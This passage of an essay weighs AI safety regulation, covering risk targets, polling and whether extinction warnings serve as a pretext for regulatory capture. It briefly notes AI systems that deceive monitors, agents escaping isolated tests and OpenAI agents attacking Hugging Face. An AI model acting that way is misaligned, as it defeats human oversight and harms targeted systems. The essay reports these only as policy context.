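$$\frac{1}{100{,}000}\times\frac{1}{100{,}000}=\frac{1}{10\text{ billion}}$$

The calculation fails if the controls aren't independent. This is a serious problem for AI, because a system capable of deceiving one monitor may well deceive another. Even nuclear engineers have been too optimistic. The US target for serious core damage is 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, but five reactors worldwide, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, have melted down in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or about 1 in 4,000. Four of the five were outside the United States, however.

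AI regulators could set intermediate targets, as nuclear regulators do. Damage to a reactor core often harms nobody outside the plant, but nuclear regulators limit it because it can lead to a worse accident. AI regulators could similarly limit how often AI agents escape from isolated tests, which is much easier to measure than the probability of extinction.

### What the public says

Americans tend to favor safety when pollsters ask about the trade-off. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology and national security think tank, surveyed 3,128 US adults. Of those, 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for "AI safety and data security" even if this meant developing AI more slowly, while 9% preferred developing it as quickly as possible with fewer rules.

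The wording probably led more people to choose the first answer. That answer combined safety with data security, so someone who worried only about identity theft would have chosen it too, and "maintain" suggests keeping rules that already exist. A Pew survey of 5,410 adults in August 2024 asked whether people were more concerned that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. A smaller but still large majority, 58%, said not far enough, while 21% said too far.

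Two polls from April 2023 suggest that answers also depend on whose opinions the question mentions. YouGov told 20,810 adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a six-month pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity", and 69% supported the pause. Rethink Priorities, a research group, asked 2,444 adults a question that mentioned opponents as well as supporters, and estimated that 51% supported a pause and 25% opposed it. Many people evidently had no firm view and relied partly on what they had just read.

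None of these questions included a price. People who would accept a week's delay and people who would accept a decade's could both tell Gallup they wanted AI to develop more slowly. To learn whether voters would support the delay rule, a pollster would have to tell them that it would cost each of them $850 and lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 1,000, then vary both numbers.

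## Is the survival argument a pretext for restriction?

Some voters asked by a pollster to pay $850 for the delay rule would want to know who profits from it. On September 14, 2026, President Trump wrote that AI "destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX" and that efforts to limit the technology were part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*. Other critics accept that AI may be dangerous but distrust the people who warn about it.

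Critics who call the survival argument a pretext make four different charges. Leading AI companies may want rules that burden their rivals, and officials may want control over a powerful technology. Talk of extinction may draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, and the language of emergency may shut down ordinary debate. Evidence for one charge often doesn't support the others.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

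Companies are accused of regulatory capture, in which a regulated firm or group shapes rules to serve its own interest. Small groups have an advantage here. If a rule took $1 from every American and gave it to five companies, each company would gain about $68 million and have good reason to hire lobbyists, while few people would write to Congress about losing a dollar.

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, argued in June 2023 that governments must not let big AI companies form a protected cartel "due to incorrect claims of AI risk", as The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?* reports. That October, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry".

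David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and of causing a "state regulatory frenzy" that hurt start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). In September 2026, Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the latest warnings were a coordinated "psyop" tied to the elections and to competition from open-source AI (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*).

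Andreessen borrowed his model from Bruce Yandle, who was a government economist in the 1970s. Yandle expected companies to oppose costly rules, but found that some were afraid he would get rid of them. His *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this using the example of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for the laws because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported the same laws because their legal competitors had to shut for the day. Politicians could please both groups while giving only the Baptists' reasons in public.

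According to the Cato Institute's summary, Yandle concluded that social regulation lasts when both kinds of supporter demand it. His model also predicts that the rules will be simple and uniform. Regulators like such rules because they are easy to enforce and leave less room for mistakes, while established companies like requirements that their competitors find harder to meet. A captured AI rule would probably impose the same expensive duty on every developer, large or small.

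Trump asked in his post when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Yandle's examples of businesses seeking regulation go back to the thirteenth century, when London's weavers got a clause into Magna Carta requiring all cloth to match the London dimensions, but the weavers expected to benefit. If AI rules would bankrupt the leading companies, those companies aren't seeking them to keep out competitors, and Sacks's explanation of their behavior fails.

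In Fortune (2023), Andreessen casts sincere believers in AI danger as the Baptists and people who would profit from the rules as the bootleggers. He also says that professional AI safety researchers are "paid to be doomers". But Yandle's model doesn't imply that the Baptists are mistaken, since alcohol harmed people no matter how much the bootleggers earned.

### Which companies backed the rules

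If the leading companies wanted AI safety laws to keep out competitors, we would expect them to have supported those laws. The table gives their main positions, based on public letters, statements and press reports.

| Measure | Backed it | Fought it or tried to weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Elon Musk of xAI; Anthropic, tentatively, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz |
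| California SB 53 (2025) | Anthropic | Trade groups such as TechNet; OpenAI asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the final version | Andreessen Horowitz and trade groups |
| Proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI rules (2025) | Andreessen Horowitz; lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | Anthropic |

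Most large developers opposed the strictest bill and supported federal preemption, which would have blocked state rules. This is hard to reconcile with a general effort by incumbents to gain a monopoly through regulation.

OpenAI's record gives the charge only limited support. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate that a federal agency should license the most powerful models, the kind of rule Andreessen feared. But the company urged European regulators to interpret their rules for high-risk systems narrowly, which *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) cites as an example of capture. It opposed SB 1047, and in 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". By September 2026 OpenAI was calling for mandatory national rules on outside assessments, cybersecurity and incident reporting, according to The Indian Express. A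 company that wanted licensing to keep out competitors would hardly have spent two years resisting the closest proposals legislators offered.

The charge fits Anthropic better, because it backed SB 53, welcomed the final RAISE Act and opposed the federal ban on state rules. It gave SB 1047 only tentative support, after amendments. SB 53 also mostly requires what Anthropic was already doing. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, a former congressional staffer says large companies may want the law to codify their existing practices so that competitors have to spend as much as they do. But Anthropic's biggest competitors had already published their own safety frameworks, so SB 53 gave it little advantage over them. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter warns that a rule can match a group's wishes even when the group hasn't captured anyone.

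### Whom the thresholds exempt

Whether Sacks's complaint about start-ups holds depends on who has to comply. A hypothetical AI safety law that costs each company $10 million a year would take half the revenue of a start-up with sales of $20 million, but only 0.02% of the revenue of a company with sales of $50 billion. If the law applied to everyone, it would do a lot to protect large companies from smaller competitors.

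Most of SB 53's duties apply only to companies with at least $500 million in revenue, so the start-up is exempt from them. A company just above that threshold would spend 2% of its revenue on compliance, a hundred times the largest company's share. Such a law is therefore most likely to hurt medium-sized developers that might challenge the leaders. Lawmakers could protect these developers by phasing in the duties.

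Start-ups could still lose indirectly. Many of them build on models that anyone can download and modify, such as Meta's Llama models. A developer can't recall a model after thousands of people have copied it, so a duty to prevent misuse is harder for Meta to meet than for a company that only sells access through its own servers. Opponents of SB 1047 feared that it would stop developers from releasing such models. This is the best version of the capture charge, because the rule would damage a specific business model and benefit its rivals. But OpenAI, one of those rivals, opposed the bill. The heavier burden might also be justified if downloadable models are harder to make safe.

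The delay rule would suit a bootlegger better than a disclosure law does. AI companies spend billions of dollars trying to overtake one another. If the government made them all slow down, they could save much of that money and keep selling their existing models. The rule would work like a cartel, with the government punishing any newcomer that moved faster. Financial Express' *'Fear plays into China's hands'* (2026) reports that AI-related stocks fell worldwide on the Monday after several industry leaders called for slower development, which suggests that investors didn't expect cartel profits. But the fall is only weak evidence, because OpenAI and Anthropic had not yet gone public, and chipmakers would lose sales in a slowdown even if AI developers profited.

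### Money and advocates

Companies spend far more on influencing AI policy than anyone else. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were among the founding donors of Leading the Future, a political committee that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million and opposes most state AI rules. Meta set up separate committees. By contrast, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safety rules.

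Most of this early money came from people who wanted fewer rules, but supporters of regulation also have a corporate donor in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, an early Anthropic investor, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. The pause would presumably have hurt his investment, though milder rules might have helped it. Mills reports that some supposedly independent evaluators are distrusted because they have close ties to the companies or share their funders.

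Some advocates stood to lose money. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, he refused to promise not to criticize the company, although he believed refusing would cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. Academics who want an indefinite moratorium, such as David Krueger, would gain no market share from one, though they may gain attention, donations or influence, as advocates of any cause do. Most technical safety researchers could earn at least as much by making AI more capable, so the accusation that they are "paid to be doomers" doesn't explain why they chose safety.

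### What studies of capture find

Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in early 2024, excluding anyone working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They define capture as a policy that results from industry influence and harms the public interest. In most of the 17 interviews, the experts worried that companies would use their influence to get weak rules or none. Only three interviews mentioned companies using AI policy to limit competition, and one of those experts thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when a single training run already cost a billion dollars. Another said that AI companies weren't seeking protection from competitors because they had not yet commercialized their products successfully. That reason is out of date now that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to go public.

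Most of the experts also thought that capture had not yet happened. They were describing the period before the laws in the table, and 17 interviews can't establish how often capture occurs. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator, but it also finds that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades. It points to other possible bootleggers, such as lawyers, health care providers and media companies, whose work AI threatens. A medical association, for example, could cite safety to keep AI from competing with its members.

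Research also shows that companies mostly argue against regulation. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues examined 100 news articles and found 249 examples of tactics that can lead to regulatory capture. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape and that the national interest is at stake. The counts don't measure how often these arguments succeed.

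Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined 2,664 public comments on AI to US agencies for signs that businesses overwhelm regulators with technical information. Businesses supplied less evidence than other groups in comments of the same length, and the researchers found little support for the idea that companies capture policy through comments alone. However, companies can also persuade officials in private meetings, which leave no comparable record. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

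For the delay rule, capture that weakens the rule would be worse than capture that enriches companies. If AI companies used the delay to raise their prices, doubling its cost to $1,700 a person, the rule would still be worth having, because its assumed reduction in risk is worth $10,000. If the cost stayed at $850 but the companies won so many exemptions that the rule lowered the risk by only 1 in 100,000, the reduction would be worth only $100 a person, and the government should drop the rule.

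### Control by officials

Some critics suspect governments more than companies. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defense contractor Palantir, calls one strain of AI safety thinking "Marxism-Leninism for the algorithmic age". He argues, according to the Indian Express, that it gives a small group with supposedly special knowledge the authority to restrict everyone else. Andreessen said in late 2024 that Biden administration officials had told him the government would allow only a few large AI companies and would control them. The policy Biden adopted was much milder, since it required reports on safety tests but didn't restrict releases.

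Officials can regulate badly without wanting power for its own sake. Yandle thought they mostly try to minimize their own burdens, including the cost of enforcement and the political fallout from a mistake. A limit on computing power suits those aims because it is easy to check. This is a reason to keep reviewing the limit, though a crude rule can still be the best one available.

It is reasonable to suspect that officials want control, but that suspicion also applies to officials who don't worry about extinction. Business Standard reports that the Pentagon under Trump tried to label Anthropic a security risk and that the government temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models. Trump, who calls the danger a hoax, said his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. Officials who want power over AI can invoke national security without mentioning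 human survival. The better protection is to limit their power. The Indian Express describes Senate proposals that would let courts block a model's release in the most serious cases, which is safer than leaving the decision to one official.

### Present harms

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the social effects of AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres also distrust AI companies, but for nearly the opposite reason from Andreessen. When the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter in 2023, Gebru and three colleagues replied that the harms of AI are "real and present" and come from the actions of people and companies. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labor practices. In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres argued that the movement to build artificial general intelligence uses the language of safety "to evade accountability".

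Andreessen thinks companies talk about extinction to get regulation, while Gebru and Torres think they do it to avoid regulation. Both could be right, since a company might welcome light disclosure rules about hypothetical disasters to head off expensive rules on copyright, discrimination or working conditions. Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can adequately test a system with no defined purpose, and that researchers should build systems for defined tasks instead. They don't conclude that governments should leave AI alone, and their proposal would restrict the leading companies far more than SB 53 does.

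In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about extinction distract people from present harms by showing news headlines to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about existential risk made readers more worried about catastrophes but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern. The experiments measured only immediate reactions, so they don't rule out a gradual effect on journalists or legislators.

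Lawmakers have dealt with both kinds of harm at once. In the month before he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed 17 other bills on generative AI, including several on deepfakes. The European Union's recent delay is better evidence for Gebru and Torres's argument, because it postponed the duties for high-risk systems but not those for the most capable general models. But the European Commission's reasons were practical, so it would be wrong to blame the delay on warnings about extinction.

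Companies can also distract regulators without mentioning extinction. An AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues that the industry's focus on generating text and images draws attention away from police, military and surveillance uses. *Brainrot* (2026), which argues that policymakers overlook addiction and the loss of skills, treats the problem as triage, in which officials have to decide which harms to address first. The scale of extinction is a strong reason to address it, but a regulator with a limited budget should still fund a cheap rule against discrimination before a safety program that would probably achieve nothing. Some measures, such as incident reporting and outside testing, help with both extinction risk and more immediate harms.

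### The language of emergency

The last charge is that talk of survival makes ordinary political disagreement look irresponsible. Andreessen calls fear of AI a "moral panic" and warns against letting skepticism become "hysteria", according to SiliconANGLE (2023). Securitization theory, from the field of international relations, gives a more precise account of how this could happen. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set it out in their 1998 book *Security*.

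In securitization theory, an issue becomes a matter of security when a speaker presents something as a threat to the survival of a state, a people or something else of value, and the audience accepts this. The speaker can then justify emergency measures "outside the normal bounds of political procedure", such as secrecy or rule by decree. If the audience isn't convinced, the speaker has only attempted securitization. The theory applies to both real and imaginary threats, so it can explain how an emergency claim works without showing that the claim is false.

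Yandle's model predicts rules that benefit particular companies, while securitization theory predicts rules that escape normal scrutiny. So far, AI safety advocates have mostly failed to produce the second kind. Legislators in California and New York debated and amended their bills for months, and the governors weakened them through a veto and negotiations. The main exception is Biden's 2023 reporting order, which relied on a law written for national defense. A worldwide moratorium with mandatory inspections would be a much larger departure from normal politics.

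A government that always waited for full debate would handle some real emergencies badly. But a claim that human survival is at stake shouldn't exempt anyone from explaining how a measure would work or what it would cost.

### Motives on both sides

If an executive who wants a monopoly claims that advanced AI could escape human control, the motive has no bearing on whether the claim is true. Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply from another venture capital firm, criticizes Andreessen for psychoanalyzing people who worry about AI instead of answering them.

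Motives do matter when listeners have to take someone's word. Suppose a company has a 90% chance of warning about a danger if it is real and an 80% chance if it isn't, because the warning helps the company either way. Someone who thought the danger 5% likely should raise that estimate to only about 5.6% after hearing the warning. If the warning came instead from an independent expert, who had a 90% chance of giving it if the danger were real and a 20% chance if it weren't, the estimate should rise to about 19%. A strong enough ulterior motive makes a warning almost worthless as evidence, but it doesn't make the danger any less likely. Motives matter less when others can check the evidence, as outside investigators did after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

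AI companies have exaggerated risks before. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of its GPT-2 language model for fear of misuse, then released it about nine months later after finding "no strong evidence of misuse". This is a fair reason to discount similar warnings, but withholding its own product was unlikely to gain OpenAI market share. The episode is also weak evidence about current systems, which can write and run software and coordinate with one another.

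The same suspicion applies to people who oppose restrictions. Wei and colleagues question whether some corporate accusations of regulatory capture are sincere, and cite Andreessen and LeCun among their examples. Trump's 2026 financial disclosures show that he spent millions of dollars on shares in companies pursuing AI, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, according to The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) found that five of the 17 people who wrote a prominent call for "evidence-based" AI policy had undisclosed business ties.

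Rivalry with China is at least as useful a pretext as extinction. Experts told Wei and colleagues that companies regularly urge policymakers to avoid regulation so that the United States can win an "AI arms race". In Yandle's terms, people who sincerely fear Chinese dominance are the Baptists, and investors who want fewer rules are the bootleggers. Dudley (2018), in *Bootleggers & Baptists*, considers the pattern universal and applies it to deregulation too. The appeal to China can also be an attempt at securitization, since it presents defeat as intolerable and domestic objections as help for an enemy. Safety advocates also appeal to rivalry with China. Anthropic has long supported strict limits on chip exports to China, which would hold back some of its competitors.

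The Chinese threat may still be real, and faster growth may still be valuable. Many of the people involved probably believe what they say. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that AI company leaders are selected for believing in the technology's benefits and expect large personal rewards from it. They could sincerely lobby against restrictions and still be wrong about the risk.

### Signs of a sincere proposal

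A company's proposal is more credible if the rule would restrict the company itself the most, but the cost to the company should be counted net of what it would gain from its rivals' losses. Suppose a testing rule would cost the company proposing it $100 million and a smaller rival $60 million. If the rival left the market and the proposer took over $200 million of its profits, the proposer would come out $100 million ahead. The proposal would be more credible if the company supported exempting the smaller rival, or applying the rule only to the most capable models while its own model was in the lead.

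A company's survival argument is also more credible if the company acts before anyone else has to. Mark Zuckerberg says Meta delayed its Muse agent over safety concerns without demanding that other companies do the same, and Anthropic promised to let in outside evaluators before its competitors had agreed to. Such steps require some sacrifice, but a company can also delay a product because it isn't ready and say the reason is safety. Lobbying is harder to fake if legislators publish the company's letters and records of its meetings, so that anyone can compare them with its speeches.

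Who enforces the rule is another sign. Jack Dorsey, the former chief executive of Twitter, supports independent evaluation but objects that "protecting a company's commercial advantage is not a 'safety goal'". Microsoft's Satya Nadella likewise warns against concentrating oversight in a handful of companies. A sincere proposer should accept inspectors it doesn't choose or pay and let outside researchers publish unfavorable results.

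Finally, people on either side should be able to say what evidence would change their minds. In his 2023 essay, Andreessen asked what would falsify the claim that AI could kill everyone, and how anyone would know the danger was getting close. Advocates of the delay rule could answer by publishing a standard for ending the delay. Opponents could name the test results that would persuade them to hold a system back.
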